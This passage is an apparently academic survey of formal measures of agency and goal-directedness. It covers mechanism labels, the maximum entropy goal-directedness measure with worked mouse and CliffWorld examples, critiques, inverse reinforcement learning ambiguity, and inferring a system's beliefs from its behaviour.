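The procedure needs to know in advance which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues don't define a mechanism, even though the result depends on the label. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.)

In one example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes to it. One observer treats the location of the cheese as a mechanism, because it determines what the mouse gets by going left. When the cheese moves, the mouse's policy changes from "go right" to "go left", so this observer finds an agent. Another observer treats the location as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see. The mouse's policy is then always "go to the cheese", so this observer finds no agent. Yet both observers describe essentially the same causal relationships.

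Ryan Carey raised a similar problem in the comments on the paper. The variables of a physical system aren't already divided into two layers, and Carey doubts there is a right answer to whether, for example, a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural division between mechanisms and other variables. An appendix to the paper describes a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The machines' payout rates affect what the program wins in the first round, and its winnings affect how it plays in the second. If the observer leaves the first round's events out of the model, an arrow goes from the payout rates to the program's policy. The payout rates and the policy are mechanisms because they govern a whole series of rounds, while each choice and each win belongs to a single round.

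This answers much of the objection. The cheese's location is an object-level variable if the experimenters choose it at random every day, and a mechanism if they leave the cheese in the same place for weeks. The two observers could settle their disagreement by checking where the cheese has been.

The second observer could also add mechanisms to his model and test them. Suppose the experimenters start moving the cheese to the other side whenever the mouse sets off. If the mouse learns to run away from the cheese, it is an agent for both observers, but if it keeps running towards the cheese forever, it is an agent only for the first. So the labels matter mainly for systems that respond to what they perceive but never change their rule for responding.

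The observer still has to decide how long a round lasts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation happens on different timescales. When the weather turns cold, a person can put on a coat within minutes, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes, which would give degrees of agency instead of a yes or no. Leventov adds that a single event can lead people to change their policy in the middle of a round, and that other people can anticipate this. No choice of round therefore keeps a person's policy fixed within it.

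### Models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so it resembles a frozen policy. But its behaviour can change during a conversation, because its input includes the earlier messages. If a user mentions that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, the model may stop using that command.

If a round is a whole conversation, the model's policy is a fixed function from the conversation so far to the next reply, and the news about the command is just another input. If a round is one task within the conversation, the policy is the model's way of handling a task, and the news has changed it. Under the second definition of a round, a language model can be an agent even if we don't count its training as part of the system.

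Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study systems that adapt in this way. They describe such a system as a fixed policy that takes the change in its environment as one of its inputs. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and must make good decisions without first experimenting on them. Richens and Everitt prove that any system that performs well under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, such as classification, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that edits files. But it shows that a system can adapt well while its policy, in the broader sense, never changes.

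Some systems also keep training while they work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares language model agents that learn from a series of related tasks by keeping their experience in the context, by updating their weights, or by both. Adding one form of reinforcement learning improved average performance with every method of managing the context. When a system trains during normal operation, an observer can find a process that adapts without looking back at how the system was created.

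In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) ran an experiment on language model agents that is close to the one Kenton and colleagues describe. Each agent had three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed during the session without warning, and the agent could detect this only from its tools' successes and failures. Ye then split each run into branches with the same history. The reliable group changed again in some branches and stayed the same in a control branch.

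When the third group became reliable for the first time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, compared with 98% in the control branch. Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 80% to 39%. GPT-5.5 succeeded partly by using several groups at once, which would work whichever group was reliable. It did so in response to the change, since it called all three groups on 51% of turns after the change and only 16% in the control branch. A model that had always used several groups at once could have succeeded without adapting.

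Ye also scored, from 0 to 1, how consistently the agents called tools in the reliable group. Adding an instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86, but Gemini's only from 0.25 to 0.32. How well such a system adapts therefore depends on its instructions as well as its weights, and an observer has to decide whether the instructions are part of the system.

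Even GPT-5.5's higher score doesn't show that the model has a goal in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because the experiment doesn't test for a terminal arrow. Such a test would have to make the choice of tool irrelevant to the outcome and check whether the model still switched tools when their reliability changed.

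## Goal-directedness as predictability from a utility function

Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies a variable as a decision or not, and their proof assumes that agents act optimally. A mouse that goes to the cheese four times out of five violates that assumption, although most people would say it is after the cheese. At NeurIPS 2024, MacDermott and colleagues presented *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure that gives such a mouse a score. Like the agents-and-devices formalism, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but it compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, not with predictions based on a mechanism.

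### How the measure works

A utility function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because systems differ in how well they pursue their goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model for each expected utility that some policy could reach. Each model is the policy with the highest *entropy*, a measure of randomness, among those that reach that expected utility. Entropy is highest when every action is equally likely, and zero when the policy always takes the same action in the same situation.

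Among the policies that fit an observer's assumptions, the most random one adds the fewest new assumptions. For example, an observer who assumes only that a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time has no reason to predict that it also favours left turns.

The observer then picks the model policy that best predicts the system and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | inputs) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

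Here U is the utility function, π is the system's policy, and m ranges over the model policies for U. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of actions available at D. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that come up when the system follows π. So MEG is the negative log likelihood of a uniform guess minus that of the best model policy for U.

When there is only one decision, every model policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β rises above zero, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest expected utility, and as β falls below zero, on those with the lowest.

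### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The mouse gets a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, so its expected utility is 0.6.

The model that best predicts this mouse also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

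The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

| Chance of going to the cheese | Rationality parameter | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score of 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time measures the evidence from a single choice, which is why it may look low. Over a hundred choices, the evidence adds up to about 19, which typically favours the goal over a uniform guess by a factor of more than 200 million.

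A completely predictable system can still score zero for goal-directedness with respect to a given utility function. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so the best model that assumes it wants cheese assigns equal probability to left and right.

### What the theorems establish

Utility functions have no natural unit, so a good measure shouldn't change when someone doubles all the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't change when an observer multiplies the utilities by any number except zero or adds a constant. A simpler method, common in inverse reinforcement learning, fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, this method gives a log probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem to pursue the cheese more strongly just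 because the units changed. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the prediction the same.

The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the measure concerns how unlikely a policy's result is to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is no more accidental than always finding it. An observer who wants to know whether a system serves someone's interests or works against them can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance.

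MEG is never below zero, and a uniformly random policy scores zero. The upper limit is the sum of log n_D over the decisions, where n_D is the number of actions available at decision D. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several actions are equally good, even an optimal policy scores less. For example, a policy that always takes one of two equally good moves out of four scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, while one that always takes the only good move out of four scores log 4 = 1.39.

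If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, the only model policy is the uniform guess, so the MEG score is zero. MEG therefore needs no special rule for this case, such as Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a non-trivial agent.

The same reasoning applies to goals that a system can't influence. If nothing the mouse does affects the weather, every policy has the same expected utility for sunshine. The most random policy is again the uniform guess, so the mouse's MEG towards sunshine is zero.

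MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system's MEG towards the intermediate variables linking its decisions to a later outcome is at least as high as its MEG towards the outcome itself. This holds if an observer who knows the intermediate variables would learn nothing more about the outcome from the decisions. In the proof, they score each intermediate state by the utility it leads to on average. This new utility function gives every policy the same expected utility as the old one, so it produces the same predictions.

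It follows that a system that pursues something next week must also look goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, so an observer doesn't have to watch indefinitely to find evidence of long-term goals. This holds only if the description of tomorrow's state is complete enough. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so it scores zero towards its position alone but the full 0.69 towards its position and the cheese's location together. The converse of the theorem is false, since a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 towards its position and zero towards getting the cheese.

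### Calculating it

For a system that makes many decisions in a row, MacDermott and colleagues adapt *soft value iteration*. This algorithm works backwards from the last step, setting each action's value to its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available next. For any given β, these values determine the probability the model assigns to each action.

To find the best β, the program compares the utility the system gets with the utility the model would get. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the program could start at β = 0, where the model's expected utility is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6, and raise β until the model's is also 0.6. The predictive score has a single peak as β varies, so this search can't get stuck at a wrong answer. For a perfect system, the best β is infinite, so the program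 approaches the maximum score without reaching it.

Often the observer doesn't know what the goal might be. Someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues define MEG as the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. They use a neural network as the utility function and adjust its parameters along with β. This search may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

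Both algorithms require running policies other than the system's own in its environment, because a recording of the system's behaviour doesn't show what other actions would have achieved. Neither requires a causal graph.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one extra square upwards. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

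One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the MEG of the optimal policy for each size. "Known utility" means MEG towards the actual reward, and "unknown utility" means the highest MEG the neural network found.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

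The paper attributes the fall in the first column to larger goals being easier to reach, which makes reaching them weaker evidence of optimisation. However, the score rises again from three goal squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. The policy therefore looks strongly directed towards those squares alone, although that isn't the goal it was given. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, probably because the search missed the best utility function.

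The other experiment made the policies worse by adding random moves. With 10% randomness, MEG was 2.4 with respect to the actual reward and 26.1 when the utility function was treated as unknown. At 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that acts optimally 90% of the time. A likely reason is how MEG models mistakes. It uses the most random policy at a given level of reward, which makes its mistakes where they lose little reward, whereas a policy that sometimes moves at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model of an agent, which errs at random with a fixed probability, should predict these mistakes much better. Two observers who assume the same goal can therefore disagree about how goal-directed a policy is if they expect different kinds of mistakes.

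### What the observer has to choose

MEG doesn't require a prior over goals, and unlike Kenton and colleagues' procedure, it doesn't require the observer to label mechanisms. The observer still makes several choices that affect the score.

A measurement of goal-directedness depends partly on the choice of *target variables*, the variables that the utility function may take as inputs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, because some utility function gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes therefore wouldn't reveal much. They recommend leaving the system's actions out of the target variables, and mention penalising complicated utility functions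 as an alternative.

An observer can also leave out a variable that influences the system's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model crossing a grid that contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. An observer whose only target variable was the goal square would count those moves as noise. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

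The score also depends on the *class of utility functions* considered. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. With more target variables the class can be enormous, but enlarging it never lowers the score, because MEG uses only the best utility function in the class. If two observers watch the same system, the one who considers more goals will therefore find at least as much goal-directedness, assuming each finds the best function in their class. In the agents-and-devices formalism, by contrast, spreading the prior over thousands of goals that predict badly could erase the evidence for an agent.

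The score also depends on the *grain of the actions*, or how finely the observer divides them. Suppose an observer splits "right" into "right slowly", "right at a walk" and "right at a run", but leaves "left" as one action. Now only one of the four actions reaches the cheese when it is on the left, but three do when it is on the right. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.84 on average instead of 0.69, although neither the mouse nor the target has changed.

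Finally, MEG depends on the situations in which the observer tests the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action. For example, one robot might enter a maze where each step has only one good move, while another enters an open field where most moves are equally good. The first robot can then score much higher, even if both would act identically in either place.

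A high score in one set of situations doesn't guarantee good predictions in another, even if the observer has the right utility function. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does for its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the existing data but lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients, and an observer can't tell which model the AI relies on. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI might rate the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first.

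### Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MEG using several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese. All strategies for getting cheese are then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

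This would be a serious problem if MEG measured only how close a policy is to optimal, but MEG also subtracts the score of a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is zero, by the theorem about goals that a system can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. They are right, but the result is acceptable if MEG measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way.

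The objection still partly holds, because MEG describes a policy in a particular environment rather than the agent alone. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze is looking for cheese in the ordinary sense, but its MEG towards cheese is zero. To detect that goal, the observer would have to test the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

In another example, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so Rajcic and Søgaard argue that its optimal behaviour is the same as its random behaviour, though they accept that the theorem may deal with this case. The theorem does so if the observer models the stone as having no choice, or only choices that make no difference. But if the observer lists the possible actions as left, right and stay, the stone always takes one of the two actions that miss the cheese, so it scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 for avoiding cheese. To get the sensible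 answer, the observer must already know that the stone can't move.

The next variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem applies depends on how the observer formalises the case. The theorem as stated requires that the causal graph has no path from the choice to the outcome, and an observer might draw one. But the proof only uses the condition that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here with or without the path, so MEG is still zero. If the observer also records when the mouse falls in, the mouse's choices may affect the outcome, and MEG can be above zero. So the formula handles the original example, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on the choice of variables.

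Their objection about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. They ask how to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time. If a mouse has only ever encountered cheddar, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" lead to the same predictions and have the same MEG. Offering the mouse other cheeses might distinguish these two goals, but the same problem could then arise with a more detailed goal, such as getting a particular brand of cheddar or getting cheddar today.

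When the data distinguish between two possible goals, MEG tends to favour the narrower one. Suppose a mouse chooses among cheddar, brie and an empty dish, and always takes the cheddar. Its MEG is 1.10 for cheddar and 0.41 for cheese in general. The higher score for cheddar is reasonable if the mouse wouldn't settle for brie, but a mouse that only slightly prefers cheddar would happily eat brie if there were no cheddar. Similarly, in CliffWorld, the policy looked more directed towards the nearest squares than towards the whole goal. An observer can remove the brand, the day or the cheddar from the target variables, but MEG doesn't determine which to remove.

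Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that each watch the other's move while choosing their own. The causal graph then contains a loop, which ordinary causal models don't allow, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation. Treating the second mouse as part of the first one's environment would avoid the loop, but the observer would then have to guess or test how the second mouse responds to different behavior. This is because MEG compares the first mouse's policy with policies it doesn't follow, and the second mouse might have responded differently to those.

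### The five test cases

MEG gives the falling stone a high score if the observer models its direction as a choice among up, down, left and right, and its height as the target variable. The score is high because the stone always moves in the direction that lowers it most. Newton's laws predict the same motion, but MEG doesn't compare the goal-based prediction with theirs. The lack of this comparison is its main disadvantage relative to the agents-and-devices formalism, which would classify the stone as a device.

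The thermostat gets the maximum MEG score for the same reason. Each time it switches the heater on or off, it takes the better of two actions, and following a short rule doesn't lower its score.

The MEG of the rock in the pipe depends on the test. If the rock could have been any of a thousand sizes and only one would block the pipe, its MEG is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the observer instead tests it in pipes of a thousand different widths, equally common, the rock does no better than one of random size and its MEG is zero.

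AlphaGo's policy network would probably have a high MEG towards winning, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because soft value iteration would have to cover every possible game of Go. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values by sampling. The observer's ability to plan therefore limits how well anyone can measure MEG for a system like this, even though it isn't part of the definition.

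The trained policy with frozen weights scores well in situations like those in its training. Suppose it controls the mouse in the row and always finds the cheese. If someone then swaps "left" and "right", it misses the cheese every time, but its MEG is still 0.69. The signed version of MEG would reveal the change, and so would mixing the two kinds of trial. If half the trials have swapped controls, the policy gets the cheese half the time and its MEG falls to zero.

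### Groups, capabilities and hidden states

Jørgensen and colleagues have since applied a similar predictive test to groups, including under interventions, but they assume optimal choices instead of maximally random ones. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. The baseline predicted no change. When the countries took the median vote, the model's error was 89% smaller than the baseline's. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9% larger. So, with the same kinds of citizens, treating a country as an agent helped an observer predict its pollution under the first voting rule but not the second.

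Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG confuse goal-directedness with capability. A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't care or because it has a poor sense of smell. They define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the capabilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance)

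Suppose the mouse with an expected utility of 0.6 can smell the cheese perfectly. A random mouse gets 0 and the best possible result is 1, so this mouse's score is 0.6. If its sense of smell identifies the correct side only 80% of the time, the best it can do is 0.6, so its score is 1. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. The new score is negative for a system that does worse than chance.

To estimate a language model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues divide a task into parts and test each separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. They first measure the size of the model's errors when it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. This addresses a weakness of MEG, but the observer now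 has to decide which capabilities are relevant. A score above 1 would mean that the observer had misjudged the model's capabilities.

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input, so that the measure would use more than behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, took a similar approach with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They represented each state of the grid by the model's average activations in that state, and fitted a utility function that made the model's moves as probable as possible. Unlike MEG, their method uses only one-step lookahead and a fixed β.

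When Okcu and colleagues used activations from before the model reasoned, and forced it to move at that point, the fitted utility function correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves. A uniform guess among four moves would get 25%. After the model had reasoned, the figure was 45.2%. The same method worked much better on the moves of an optimal planner, so the low figures aren't simply a failure of the method. Because the fit depends so much on whether the model has reasoned yet, an observer who uses hidden states has to choose when to measure them.

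## How many different goals fit the same system

MEG measures how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour, but several goals may predict the same behaviour equally well. Some of the uncertainty about which goal the system has comes from short records of its behaviour and limited computing power. But an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never come up, could predict all of its behaviour and might still not know what it is trying to do.

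### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They asked which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Ng and Russell noted that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same policy.

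Their theorem reduces the problem to a list of inequalities. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. Then π is optimal if and only if

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a), for every state s and action a

Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so an observer who knows the environment and the policy can write down all the inequalities and solve them. A reward of zero in every state is always a solution, because it makes both sides of every inequality zero and therefore makes every policy optimal. A mouse that always finds the cheese may therefore have no goal and just happen to take that route.

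Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that they can't. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which is the same list after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They also classify the zero reward as representational ambiguity, because no experiment can rule it out. But replacing a reward for cheese with the zero reward is more than a change of units, because it changes the claim from "the mouse wants cheese" to "the mouse wants nothing".

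*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1 and an empty dish at 0, and an observer wants to know how much it values bread. If the mouse chooses cheese over bread, the observer learns only that bread is worth at most 1. The observer could then offer a choice between bread for certain and a 50% chance of cheese. If the mouse takes the bread, bread is worth at least 0.5, and the observer can next offer bread or a 75% chance of cheese. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine the value of bread to within about 0.001.

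Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can create any environment on a fixed set of states and actions can remove all the experimental ambiguity in this way, to any desired precision, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so it doesn't cover a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

### Planners and rewards

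If a system can make mistakes, the observer has to infer both its goal and how well it plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and carelessness. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

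"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The result holds even when the observer already knows the person's whole policy and the environment.

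Here are three pairs that fit the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time:

| Planner | Reward for cheese | Chance of going to the cheese | How to please the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option 80% of the time | +1 | 80% | Give it cheese |
| Picks the worse option 80% of the time | −1 | 80% | Keep cheese away |
| Ignores rewards and goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0 | 80% | Nothing makes a difference |

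In the top row, the mouse is a fairly competent cheese-seeker. In the middle row, it dislikes cheese but is very bad at avoiding it. In the bottom row, it has a habit but no goal. If the mouse's misses follow a rule, such as turning away on every fifth trial, there is also a pair in which it never makes a mistake. Its planner always picks the best option, and its reward is 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise.

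More experiments don't help an observer choose between these pairs. Suppose the experimenters swap the effects of "left" and "right" and the mouse learns to change direction. A cheese-seeker would do that, but so would a cheese-hater with an inverted planner, because the swap also changes which option is worse. The habit also fits if the observer's description of it lists a response to each possible situation, including those that follow a swap. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents act optimally, which rules out the inverted planner. MEG gives seeking and avoiding the same score by design.

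But anyone who wants to help the mouse has to choose. Suppose a helper must decide whether to leave out cheese that may be worth +1 or −1 to the mouse. Either decision could leave the mouse 1 worse off than the other would have. The safest strategy is to toss a coin, which leaves the mouse 1/2 worse off on average than the better decision, whichever value the cheese has. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that this is typical. If any reward function is possible, every strategy does at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome under some reward function.

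### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

A program that outputs a planner and a reward that together fit a policy needs only a few more instructions to output the policy itself, by applying the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. It also takes only a few instructions to turn the policy into a pair with a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy. The program for this pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair.

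Similarly, to turn the cheese-seeker into the cheese-hater, a program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. The two planner-reward pairs therefore have almost the same length, and a preference for simplicity can't favour either by much. Choosing a programming language in which the cheese-seeker has an extremely short code would just build the preferred answer into the language.

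Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people the reasonable pair is *more* complex than the habit. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to specify how much of each bid was bias, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgements vary between cultures, and may vary from day to day in the same person, so they contain information that isn't in the policy. This part of the argument is informal, and it is more convincing for people than for the mouse, whose reasonable pair takes only a couple of lines and so comes close to a tie on simplicity.

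Other versions of the principle also fail. Preferring the simplest reward favours the habit explanation, because its reward is zero everywhere, while preferring the simplest planner favours the explanation that the mouse always does exactly what it wants, whatever that is. Penalising slow programs, as the speed prior does, doesn't count against the habit explanation either, because following a policy directly takes no longer than working it out from a reward.

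To pick the worse option reliably, though, the inverted planner must work out what each option leads to, just as a good planner does. Most people wouldn't say that a system is failing if it needs that much skill to get its results. Dennett's rule of first assuming that a system is rational would also rule out the inverted planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

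Evolution doesn't justify the assumption. A mouse that hated food would starve if its planner worked normally, but with an inverted planner it would eat as much as any other mouse. Natural selection acts on what mice do, and the pairs all produce the same behavior.

### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

Bellot and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the observer knows the system's goal but not its beliefs. In their example, a medical AI chooses treatments for patients who also take a blood pressure drug. The observer can work out the range of the AI's possible beliefs with simple arithmetic.

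In the existing data, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the drug would produce. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A works for half, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. B might work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse, so the AI might believe that B's total advantage is any value from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

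These limits are exact, because for any value between them, some model of the disease fits all the data and gives that value. More computing power therefore wouldn't narrow the range, but more relevant data would. If the treatments had the same success rates but more than two thirds of the patients already had that blood pressure, B's known advantage would exceed the unknown part, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B. Data from several environments can also narrow the range.

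The calculation depends on three assumptions. The AI must be *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about what each treatment does to its current patients are correct. It must choose whatever it expects to produce the most utility, and the observer must be able to see that utility in the data. Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when they relax some of these:

| Assumption | B's advantage, as the AI sees it |
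|---|---|
| All three hold | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the test result is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI pursues something with no known link to the test result | −1 to 1 |

The last row covers every possible value, so without some assumption about the goal, the AI's behaviour with its current patients implies nothing about what it will do with new ones. The same is true if someone tells the AI that blood pressure now works differently in its patients but doesn't say how, because the AI might then believe anything about the change.

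An observer can't infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behavior even if all three assumptions hold. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the AI thinks a treatment would have worked equally well for the same patient if the patient had belonged to another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, when utility runs from 0 to 1, the possible values for the difference in utility always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, or "equally well". So no amount of data about the AI's choices and their results can show that it sees its decisions as unfair in this sense, or as close to fair.

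### Two programs for the same move

An observer who can look inside a system may be able to tell apart explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will.

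Suppose Alice is a program. If it estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%, its goal is to win money. If it instead estimates its chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below 50%, its goal is for Bob to win. Both programs make the same call, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart.

This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. The programmer could have given it any name, and the parts of a brain have no labels, so the observer needs some other way to decide what an internal state represents.

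The sign of a reward raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer opens up a robot mouse and finds that it stores −1 for cheese and picks the option with the lowest number. The minus sign is only a convention, although it can make the robot resemble the inverted planner. Programmers often write software that minimises a cost, and nobody concludes that the software is designed to fail. Looking inside can show that the robot compares outcomes instead of following a fixed habit, but it doesn't automatically show whether the robot's goal is to reach a given outcome or avoid it.

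### Reading internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a precise test for whether a machine's internal states can represent beliefs. The machine produces a fixed output in each state, then receives an input and moves to a new state. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a decision problem in which the agent has to infer the state of the world from imperfect signals.

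The observer chooses a POMDP and an *interpretation map*, ψ, which assigns to each machine state m a probability distribution over the hidden states of the POMDP. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. The beliefs must change by Bayes' rule. If the machine moves from state m to state m′ after input i, then for every hidden state h,

ψ(h | m′) = P(h and i | m) / P(i | m)

where the right-hand side comes from the attributed belief at m and the rules of the POMDP. Also, the machine's output in every state must be the best action for the belief that the map assigns to that state.

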